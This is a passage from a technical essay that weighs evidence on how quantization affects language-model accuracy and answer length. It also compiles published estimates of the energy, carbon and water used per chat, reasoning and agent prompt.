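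Compression mainly changes decisions on which the original model was nearly undecided. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of decisions that change depends on how many were close calls. In a close call, a small error can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so gains and losses can roughly cancel. Someone who keeps asking new questions may never notice, but a company that has checked the original model on its own cases can't assume that the results still hold for the compressed one.

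Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure agreement one token at a time. If p(k) and q(k) are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to token k, their expected acceptance rate is the average over many positions of

Σ min(p(k), q(k))

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. At best, the two models then choose the same token 90 per cent of the time. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, made with the QTIP method, kept 99.9 per cent of the original's average benchmark score but had an acceptance rate of only 0.954, so it would differ from the original at about one token in 22.

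Helcig and colleagues also varied the number of bits from layer to layer to find how far four models could shrink. Depending on the model, they needed 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight to keep 99 per cent of the benchmark score, and 5.0 to 6.6 bits to raise the acceptance rate to about 0.99.

### Large evaluations at 8 and 4 bits

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations across all three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model family. They compared the 16-bit originals with versions in three compressed formats: 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, 8-bit integer weights and activations, and 4-bit integer weights only. They tuned the compression settings on an older suite of academic tests, then checked the results on a harder one. The table gives recovery in per cent.

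| Model size | Test suite | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | older | 99.3 | 100.3 | 98.7 |
| 8 billion | harder | 101.2 | 101.5 | 96.1 |
| 70 billion | older | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| 70 billion | harder | 100.0 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| 405 billion | older | 100.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| 405 billion | harder | 99.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 |

Compression is unlikely to have improved the models, so the figures above 100 indicate how much the scores vary by chance. The 96.1 per cent looks worse than it is, because the original scored only 27.6 on the harder suite and the 4-bit model scored 26.5. In coding tests, the 4-bit models kept 98.9 per cent of the original score. The wording of the answers changed more than the scores did. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap with the original's answers was about 0.7 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the smallest,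 while similarity in meaning stayed at 0.95 or above.

These results come from carefully tuned compression. An earlier study reported that the 405-billion-parameter model lost 10 points when compressed to 8-bit integers. Kurtić and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.7 points with better settings.

Basta tested ten quantization configurations on three smaller models, with 32-bit originals as the baseline. The 8-bit methods mostly stayed within 2.5 per cent of the original score. Results for the 4-bit methods varied widely, most of all on Phi 3.5 Mini, the smallest of the three. The original Phi solved 51.8 per cent of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. The AWQ and GPTQ versions solved 43.3 and 44.5 per cent, and the version in bitsandbytes' NF4 format solved 17.1 per cent. On a test of general knowledge, the NF4 version's score dropped only from 68.1 to 64.8 per cent.

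Some of Basta's figures are too noisy to rank the methods. The mathematics test, GSM8K, was run on about 131 questions, a tenth of the usual number, so each question is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.1 per cent before 4-bit GPTQ compression and 82.4 per cent after it, an improvement that is hard to believe.

Šubić compared five quantized settings with the 16-bit originals for six sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. On MetaBench, a condensed test of knowledge and reasoning, the share of the original score kept with AWQ rose steadily with model size, from 90.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 98.3 per cent at 32 billion. The 8-bit integer settings showed no such trend, and neither did some of the other benchmarks. Šubić's conclusion that larger models are more resilient goes further than the paper's results section, which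 reports no clear pattern overall.

Results for newer models are similar. Helcig and colleagues found that the official 4-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B kept 99.9 per cent of its average score. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B kept 97.6 per cent, but its score on one of the seven benchmarks fell from 71.2 to 60.0. They also found that leaving out the zero-point, as most software does, has a small effect on average scores but a larger one on a difficult knowledge test, where a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B kept 88.4 per cent of its score with a zero-point and 82.5 per cent without one.

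The number format also affects accuracy. According to *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), models in standard MXFP4 were on average 10 per cent less accurate than models in NVFP4, and two adjustments to the method cut the gap to under 1 per cent.

On this evidence, premise 1 is fairly safe at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it holds for many models with 7 billion parameters or more if someone chooses the method carefully and tests the result on the intended task.

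### Where the losses concentrate

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of them on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with AWQ as the compression method.

| Model size | 16-bit original | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
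|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

With weights compressed to 4 bits, no model lost more than 2 points. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost over 16 points and the largest lost about 3. When the activations and the KV cache were also compressed to 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 10.4, even with the best method tested.

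An unsuitable method can ruin a model. QuaRot's 4-bit cache worked well on the two larger models but cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.3 to 6.3 per cent, while a different method kept it at 61.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues traced QuaRot's failure to unusually large outliers in the smaller model's keys and values.

Compression reduces accuracy more on harder questions. When Liu and colleagues compressed the weights, activations and cache of the 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on problems from an American mathematics competition, 1.4 on a mixed set and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found a larger difference when they compressed Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with AWQ. Its average fell from 72.5 to 45.7 per cent on reasoning tests but only from 63.7 to 60.3 on general tests,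 so the general tests alone would not have revealed the larger loss. On the 2025 competition problems, its score fell from 76.7 to 20.0 per cent. That set had only 30 problems, and the other tests used 100 questions each, but the drop is too large to be noise.

There is less evidence on long prompts. Kurtić and colleagues used RULER, a benchmark that tests retrieval and reasoning over prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 4-bit models scored slightly lower than the uncompressed ones, with 81.1 compared with 82.8 at 8 billion parameters and 82.2 compared with 83.3 at 70 billion. A single score for all those lengths could hide a larger loss at the longest ones. The 405-billion-parameter model was too expensive to test.

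Findings conflict for languages other than English. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) examined four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Performance fell more on average in languages with non-Latin scripts, and losses tended to be larger in languages where the model had seen less training text. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such disadvantage in Llama 3.3 70B, and calibrating the compression on text in other languages didn't help those languages. The 2025 result comes from one large model, and large models tolerate compression well. It also relies on automatic scoring, whereas the 2024 study used human judges, who found compressed models' writing in other languages noticeably less natural.

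Truthfulness seems slightly more fragile than general knowledge. Kurtić and colleagues found the lowest recovery in the older suite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Compression to 4 bits lowered the score from 54.5 to 52.8 at 8 billion parameters and from 60.7 to 59.8 at 70 billion, but did not change it at 405 billion. Šubić found losses at every size of Qwen3 and concluded that the method matters more than the size.

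Neither of these two evaluations tested whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests or whether it treats social groups evenly, and good scores in arithmetic and programming don't show that it does either. Earlier work cited in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* gives some reason for concern about bias, because it found that compression disproportionately harmed rare cases. More reassuringly, Li and colleagues (2024), whose work Basta summarises, included tests of trustworthiness in an evaluation of eleven model families and found that 4-bit weights generally reduced accuracy only slightly.

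### Longer answers

A compressed model can be as accurate as the original but use more tokens to reach the answer. Lian and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that Qwen3 models wrote on six benchmarks before and after compression. The table gives the average percentage increase.

| Method | 4 billion, 4-bit | 4 billion, 3-bit | 30 billion, 4-bit | 30 billion, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 42.5 | not tested | 43.0 | not tested |
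| GPTQ | 12.0 | 48.7 | 3.7 | 19.0 |
| AWQ | 8.2 | 276.1 | 14.4 | 32.8 |
| HQQ | 6.0 | 292.1 | 3.9 | 60.1 |

Lian and colleagues found that plain rounding to 4 bits made answers 43 per cent longer. If compression lowers the energy per token by 30 per cent, the energy per answer is then 0.70 × 1.43 = 1.00 times the original, so no energy is saved. With the better 4-bit methods, answers that are 4 to 14 per cent longer would leave a saving of 27 to 20 per cent. In one of their tests, Qwen3-4B took longer to complete a benchmark in 4 bits (292 seconds) than in 16 bits (285 seconds), although the 4-bit software could generate tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

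Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that answers stay about the same length at 4 bits and grow only under heavier compression. Other results differ partly because the test questions differ. Helcig and colleagues ran all 1,319 GSM8K questions three times on Qwen3-8B and found 2.9 per cent more reasoning at 4 bits. Failed attempts do not explain the increase, because it remained among questions that the original and compressed models both answered correctly. On the same easy benchmark, Lian and colleagues found increases of 1.6 and 5.5 per cent with GPTQ, but the smaller model's reasoning grew by 27.8 per cent on a set of multi-step puzzles.

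In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to 3 bits with AWQ. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Dividing tokens by accuracy gives about 6,100 tokens per correct answer for the original model and 49,800 for the compressed one, an eightfold increase that no plausible saving per token could offset.

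In 52 per cent of its errors, the compressed model had reached the right answer in its reasoning but then moved on to something else. It made 139 errors of this kind, compared with 19 by the original. Lotfi and colleagues compared the two models' predictions token by token and found that, as with flips, they differed most where the original was already uncertain. At those points, the compressed model was more likely to produce words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Its predictions of mathematical symbols hardly changed. Lowering the probability of 50 such words shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 per cent on average, usually without reducing accuracy.

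Choosing the right calibration text can help even more. When Lian and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit GPTQ model on worked mathematics problems instead of Wikipedia articles, its accuracy rose from 28 to 65 per cent and its reasoning shrank from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000.

These studies did not measure how often users have to repeat a request. The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Qwen3-4B had to call software tools over several turns. The 4-bit version wrote 13.3 per cent more reasoning but made only slightly more attempts, with tool calls rising from 7.56 to 7.85 per task.

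### What a fixed amount of memory can hold

People whose computers have limited memory must choose between a compressed large model and a smaller uncompressed one, and the compressed large model is usually better. Šubić puts a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at about 9 gigabytes in 4 bits, whereas 7 billion parameters take 14 gigabytes in 16 bits. Liu and colleagues tested an older Qwen family, in which the 4-bit model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.9 per cent and the 16-bit model with 7 billion scored 63.3. However, the larger model does more arithmetic for every token.

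This advantage has a limit. Liu and colleagues point out that their 32-billion-parameter model in 3 bits takes up about as much memory as the 7-billion-parameter model in 16 bits, roughly 14.5 gigabytes, and scores about 17 points higher on a programming benchmark. But a 14-billion-parameter model in 8 bits needs only slightly more memory, 15.7 gigabytes by Šubić's figures. It averaged 70.6 to 72.9 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests, depending on the method, compared with 69.7 to 71.3 for the 3-bit model, so going down to 3 bits to fit more than twice as many weights did not improve the average.

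Quantization also tends to beat pruning when both save the same amount of memory. *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs* (2025) found that 8-bit models outperformed models with half their weights removed, and that 4-bit models outperformed models with three quarters removed. The comparison gave pruning an advantage by leaving out the memory needed to record where the remaining weights belong. Removing half the weights and storing the rest in 8 bits also performed worse than 4-bit quantization alone.

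At very small sizes, however, pruning can do better than quantization. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Quantization down to 3 bits did almost no damage, so pruning had no advantage there. At 2 bits the full model was visibly worse. A pruned version that used the same memory, with only the experts most useful for programming stored in 4 to 5 bits, did significantly better on one coding benchmark. The two tied on a second benchmark with a broader range of programming tasks, probably because some of those tasks relied on experts that pruning had removed.

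## How much energy an answer uses

The second premise of the argument is that a compressed model uses less energy per answer. How much energy compression can save depends on how much an answer uses without it, and published figures for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten or more. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two benchmark results for the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One group of researchers measured 0.28 Wh per prompt and another measured 1.72 Wh.

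### What researchers count

The narrowest measurements cover only the accelerator, which is the graphics chip or similar processor that runs the model. The server's ordinary processor and memory also draw power, as do the spare machines that companies keep switched on so that they can answer quickly at busy times. The building needs electricity for cooling and loses some in power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so a PUE of 1.1 means the building uses 10 per cent more electricity than its computers do.

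Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured each of these parts. The median text prompt in the company's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, the rest of the server 0.06, and idle machines and building overhead 0.02 each. When the researchers counted only the accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, they got 0.10 Wh. Both figures leave out the network outside Google's data centres, the user's phone or laptop, and the training of the model.

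Google's breakdown puts the total energy use at about 1.7 times that of the chips alone. The ratio would be higher for a company with older buildings or more idle machines. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, allows for up to double.

How busy the chip is can affect the energy figure more than which parts researchers count. The 1.72 Wh for Llama matches a result from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark run by Hugging Face and Salesforce. The benchmark processes one request at a time so that models can be compared. A company with millions of users processes many requests together, so it uses much less energy per prompt. The benchmark's figure is more relevant to somebody who runs a model alone.

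### Estimates for a chat prompt

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh comes from the most detailed method. Elsworth and colleagues identified all the models that serve the Gemini app, including the small ones that classify and route prompts. They measured electricity at the power supplies of the machines running those models over at least a day, then divided the total by the number of prompts.

Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Improvements to the models account for a factor of 23 and busier machines for a factor of 1.4. These figures imply that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh commonly quoted for a ChatGPT query at the time, so part of the fall may reflect an unusually high starting point. Google's reasons for the fall include smaller distilled models, mixture-of-experts designs and low-precision arithmetic,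 but the paper does not separate their effects. The low-precision method it names is one that Google applies during training, so the fall is not evidence for training-free compression.

An average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, according to a June 2025 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He did not explain how the company arrived at the figure, and Elsworth and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts of the system it covers.

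Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, used roughly 0.3 Wh. It assumed about 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token answer, which comes to about 10¹⁴ operations. It attributes the tenfold gap between its estimate and the older figure of 3 Wh to better models and chips and to an excessive token count in the earlier calculation.

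Researchers at Microsoft built their estimate from the performance of a whole server. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, used a formula that, in simplified form, is

E = PUE × P × L / (3.6 × T)

where E is the energy per query in watt-hours, P the server's power in kilowatts, L the number of tokens in the answer, and T the number of tokens the server generates per second for all its users together. For example, a server that draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, uses 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer.

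Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, and took generating speeds from published tests of three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median was 0.31 Wh per answer, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.34 Wh, which is still quoted. They assumed that the models already run in 8-bit floating point, so subtracting the saving from 8-bit compression from 0.31 Wh would count that saving twice.

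The four figures range from 0.24 to 0.34 Wh, but they are not four independent measurements. Only Google published a measurement with its method. Oviedo and colleagues checked their estimates against tests that other researchers ran under realistic conditions. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, two sets of measurements both came to 0.21 Wh after adjustment, compared with their estimate of 0.39 Wh. We would expect the measurements to be lower, because most of them cover only the chips. Tests without batching gave results that were 4 to 20 times too high by comparison.

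The 2025 figures from Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI were still the usual reference points in late 2026. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026), published at the end of October, relies on them for its claim that an ordinary chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. That figure is reasonable for ordinary chat in a well-run data centre.

### What a median hides

Google's median is unusual because it is one model's average. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along the ranking until they reached the halfway point. They published the average for the model that served that middle prompt. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, those with very long texts or on little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average.

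The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but it can't be used to calculate total energy use. Suppose 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and 10 use 5 Wh each. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.72 Wh, and the ten heavy prompts account for 70 per cent of the electricity. If those ten used twice as much energy, the median would stay the same.

The median can also change when the models stay the same. If a company sends 49 per cent of its prompts to a small model and 51 per cent to a large one, the published figure is the large model's average. If the small model's share rises to 51 per cent, the figure drops to the small model's average, although total energy use has barely changed. Google's paper does not report how much of the 33-fold fall came from prompts moving between models. It also does not define exactly what a prompt is, as Mytton points out in *The environmental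 impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*.

Under one set of assumptions, Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each on average. This includes an extra 31 per cent for spare machines, networking and uneven demand. Without that extra, the average is 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median of 0.31 Wh. When they replaced a tenth of the queries with long reasoning ones, the total rose to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, about three fifths of it from the long queries.

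### Carbon, water and manufacture

Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. About 0.023 grams comes from electricity. The other 0.010 grams comes from manufacturing the hardware, spread over its working life, and a share of the company's direct emissions.

The estimate of emissions from electricity depends heavily on an accounting choice. Google used a market-based rate, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. For 2024 this rate was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, whereas the local grids that supplied its data centres averaged 345. At the local rate, 0.24 Wh would produce 0.083 grams, and the whole prompt about 0.09 instead of 0.03. The share from hardware and direct emissions would fall from 30 per cent to 11 per cent, so how much manufacturing matters for AI's footprint depends partly on how clean the electricity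 is.

The emissions estimate is higher still if data centres burn gas on site. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a tool for estimating the footprint of closed models, assumes this by default, with emissions of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity for a Gemini prompt would produce 0.15 grams.

Google's water figure is 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the machines' energy use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average amount of fresh water that Google's data centres consume for cooling. This average doesn't show how much of the water is used in dry regions, where a litre matters more.

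In July 2025, the French AI company Mistral published a broader life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, made with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. As Elsworth and colleagues summarise it, a 400-token answer caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. These are about 38 and 170 times Google's figures. The carbon ratio drops to 12 if Google's emissions are calculated with local grid rates, without its credit for clean energy. The remaining gap does not show that Mistral's model is 12 times worse, because the companies' disclosures differ in their boundaries, workloads and units, as Mytton warns in *Energy use of AI inference*.

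### Why reasoning takes more energy

Typical chat prompts account for a small and shrinking share of the energy used to answer prompts, because people increasingly use reasoning models. The most thorough independent measurements are in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026), which covers 46 models on seven kinds of task in 1,858 configurations. The researchers measured only the chips' energy and used the kind of software that companies run in production.

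On NVIDIA's B200 chips, with each model at its most efficient setting, a chat answer used an average of 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh. Answering a graduate-level science question with reasoning switched on used an average of 4,625 joules, or 1.28 Wh, about 25 times as much. Multiplying by 1.7, Google's factor to account for everything outside the chip, raises these averages to about 0.09 and 2.2 Wh.

Most of the difference comes from length. The reasoning answers averaged 6,988 tokens, about ten times the chat answers' 717. The energy difference is more than tenfold, so each token must also have taken more energy. Chung and colleagues separated the two causes using Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, a model that can do both tasks.

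| Qwen3 32B on one B200 chip | Chat | Reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 | 11.2 |
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Joules per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Joules per token at largest batch size | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

Even at the same batch size, a long answer uses 1.5 times as much energy per token, because the chip has to read a larger KV cache for each new token. The larger caches also limit the batch to 128 requests instead of 512, which raises the energy per token by a further factor of 1.4. Allowing for rounding, 11.2 × 1.5 × 1.4 gives the 23-fold difference.

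Batch size affects the energy used per token because a chip draws some power all the time, even when its circuits are waiting for data. A larger batch spreads that fixed draw over more tokens. Across their tests, Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, though each user waited longer for every token.

Too little memory can keep a chip from reaching an efficient batch size. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, fits on a single H100, an older NVIDIA chip, but leaves room for only 64 requests at once. With two H100s, Chung and colleagues could process 2,048 at once, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 per cent, even with the second chip to power. When memory was not the limit, adding chips at the same batch size usually increased the energy per token.

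Model design has an effect of similar size. A mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 with 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active used 3.56 times less energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, in which every parameter is active. A larger version, with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy than the 32-billion-parameter model despite having fewer active parameters, because it had to run on more chips. Lower numerical precision raised energy use in some configurations and reduced it in others.

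Energy per token rises with length, so when a compressed model gives longer answers, its energy use grows faster than its token count. Lian and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding made answers 43 per cent longer. If the extra text also forces a smaller batch, the energy per answer rises by more than 43 per cent, before counting any saving from compression.

Other estimates of the reasoning gap range from 13-fold to more than 150-fold, and differences in method explain much of the spread. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long reasoning query, with a median of 5,000 tokens, uses 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much as their ordinary query. They assumed that a server keeps generating at the same speed however long the answer gets, which leaves out the rise in energy per token that Chung and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that this assumption probably makes their estimate too low.

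The high estimates come from AI Energy Score, whose comparison of 40 open models found that reasoning used 30 times more energy on average (Fortune, 2025). A slimmed-down version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used 50 Wh for 1,000 prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, a 153-fold increase. The 50 Wh figure looks odd because it works out to 0.05 Wh per prompt, less than a thirtieth of the 1.72 Wh that the same benchmark had given for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size. Very short answers with reasoning off could explain the low figure, and would also inflate the ratio. A factor of 10 to 30 is a safer general estimate for reasoning than 150.

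### Agents

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task, calls tools such as a code editor or a search engine, reads the results and decides what to do next. One instruction from a user can make the model run dozens of times. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy policy, published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, which gives five values for energy use, including estimates for agents and for simple text. The values cover only the electricity used by the graphics chips.

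| Task | Model | Wh per task |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer | 70 billion parameters | 0.05 |
| Text answer | large mixture-of-experts | 0.31 |
| Agent task, no reasoning | 70 billion parameters | 1.14 |
| Text answer with reasoning | 70 billion parameters | 7.6 |
| Agent task with reasoning | 70 billion parameters | 50 |

The first and fourth values are the two DeepSeek results that Fortune reported, divided by 1,000. The 0.31 Wh for the large model matches Oviedo and colleagues' median only by coincidence, because their figure covers the whole server and the building. The IEA calculated the two agent values rather than measuring them. It assumed that an agent calls the model four to six times and scaled up the energy according to the number of tokens. It describes the results as indicating an order of magnitude.

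In these estimates, reasoning affects energy use more than using an agent does. A single answer with reasoning takes nearly seven times as much energy as a whole agent task without it. But both estimates share the weaknesses of the DeepSeek comparison, including the suspiciously low starting point and the lack of batching, so the exact ratio is not very reliable.

Users have tried to estimate the energy of real sessions from their own records. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) multiplied the count of each kind of token in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by an energy figure derived from Epoch AI's work. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar estimate in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026) and reported Couch's result as about 41 Wh for a median session of 24 model calls.

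Hausfather's own use was much heavier. Over eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts triggered more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The best estimate of the energy used was 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would have used about 0.3 kWh.

The model wrote only 0.4 per cent of those tokens. About 96 per cent were earlier context that the agent reread from the cache at each step. A formula based on answer length, such as Oviedo and colleagues' simplified one, therefore gives a poor estimate of the energy this kind of work uses.

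The weakest part of Hausfather's estimate is its figure for the energy needed to read a cached token. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for a cached token, and Hausfather assumed that reading one also takes a tenth of the energy, with a range of 1 to 25 per cent. But price doesn't always track energy use. When Sustainable AI Group compared closed models in September 2026, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five pairings. According to The Climate Brink, Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token that would settle the question.

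Sustainable AI Group measured the energy use of more than twenty open models in over 2,400 test runs, then estimated each closed model's energy use from the open models with the most similar performance. For the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much.

Those ratios are consistent with Hausfather's factor of about 600. Hausfather divided by the energy of a single chat prompt, but a chat session usually contains several. Hausfather also describes the use behind that figure as far heavier than most people's. It is reasonable to conclude that agent work takes tens to hundreds of times more energy than chat, depending on the task and on whether one counts prompts or sessions.

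Sustainable AI Group also found that the energy used for the same task could vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. Compressing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 makes them only four times smaller, so choosing a suitable model may save more energy than compressing an unsuitable one.

Newer closed models did not use noticeably less energy than older ones in these estimates, which seems to conflict with the IEA's statement that energy per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold each year. The two findings may both be true, because the energy needed for a fixed level of performance can fall quickly while companies use the gains to offer larger and more capable models. Sustainable AI Group also gave every model the same number of tokens, so its comparison would miss any energy a newer model saves by solving the problem with fewer tokens.

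### Ten billion queries a day

The figures for single answers make it possible to check how much of the world's data-centre electricity goes to chat. The IEA starts with 10 billion queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide and four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts that ChatGPT reported in mid-2025. It allows 1 Wh for each, about three times the usual chat figure, to leave room for some heavier requests:

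10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 = 3.65 TWh a year

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, so the queries would account for about 0.75 per cent of that. Ritchie makes a closer comparison with data centres that specialise in AI, which used 155 TWh. The queries would be about 2 per cent of that total.

Oviedo and colleagues estimate a lower total of 1.2 TWh for the same number of queries, but for that figure they assume efficiency improvements that companies have not yet made. At their baseline of 0.73 Wh per query, the total is 2.7 TWh, reasonably close to the IEA's.

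Even if compressing chat models halved the energy used by all 10 billion answers, it would save only about 1.8 TWh a year, less than 0.4 per cent of the electricity data centres use. The savings could be much larger if they extended to the work that uses the rest of the electricity, but the companies have not disclosed what that work is.

To use the full 155 TWh in a year, 10 billion queries a day would have to average 42 Wh each. That is close to the IEA's value for an agent task with reasoning and far above any estimate for chat. Agents could account for a substantial part of the total if enough people used them heavily. A billion agent prompts a day at Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh each would use 55 TWh a year, about a third of the total, but there is no evidence that people used agents on that scale in 2025.

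Training is another candidate, although Ritchie notes that the reported figures for single models are small. Grok 4, a large model from xAI, reportedly took 0.31 TWh to train. The published figures may not include the many experiments companies run or the models they train but never release. The IEA believes that inference now uses more energy than training.

Generating video uses much more energy than generating text. Chung and colleagues measured between 26,000 and 1.16 million joules per clip, or about 7 to 320 Wh, for the chips alone. Nobody can calculate the total energy used for video from these figures without knowing how many clips people generate.

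Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without opening a chatbot, such as summaries above search results, social media recommendations, advertising, translation and content moderation. Businesses also build models into office software and customer service. Much of this work may use models other than large language models, and the compression methods and savings for those could be quite different.

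An error in the estimate of total electricity use is a less likely explanation, because the IEA calculated the total from the number of servers shipped to data centres and the power they draw, not by adding up queries. This method gives a reasonable estimate of the total, but it cannot separate the electricity used for chat answers from that used for training runs or video. The IEA has asked technology companies for more systematic disclosure, including how they divide their computing capacity among these uses.

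## When compression lowers the energy of an answer, and when it does not

Premise 2 has its best chance when a chip is writing a single answer and has nothing else to do, because it then spends most of its time reading weights. The largest saving anyone could expect is easy to work out. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, including the scales. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. If it draws a steady 400 watts while it reads, one token takes

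16 GB / 3,350 GB/s × 400 W = 4.8 ms × 400 W = 1.9 J

at 16 bits, and

4.5 GB / 3,350 GB/s × 400 W = 1.3 ms × 400 W = 0.5 J

at 4 bits. That is a saving of 72 per cent.

The 400-watt figure is an assumption, but a different method gives nearly the same result. *TokenJoule* (2026), which models the energy of each operation on a chip, lists about 105 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for every byte that an A100, the H100's predecessor, reads from its main memory. At that rate, reading 16 gigabytes takes 1.7 joules and reading 4.5 gigabytes takes 0.5. Both calculations leave out the KV cache, the arithmetic and everything else the chip does between one token and the next.

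### Why the measured saving is smaller

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured the energy per output token on one H100 while models answered 100 questions from the GSM8K mathematics test. The models ran in vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to serve models. With one request at a time, two 16-bit models of about 8 billion parameters used 4.0 and 4.7 joules per token, more than twice the ideal figure. Verma also tested Qwen3 32B in 16 bits and, using AWQ, in 4 bits. The table compares the Qwen3 32B measurements with ideal figures calculated the same way for 32 billion weights.

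| Qwen3 32B, one request at a time | Ideal joules per token | Measured joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Saving | 5.5 (72%) | 4.7 (36%) |

Compression saved nearly as many joules as the calculation predicts. The percentage saving is only half the predicted one because each token also took another 5 or 6 joules that depended little on the size of the weights. This split of the energy depends on the assumed 400 watts, but the measured saving of 36 per cent does not.

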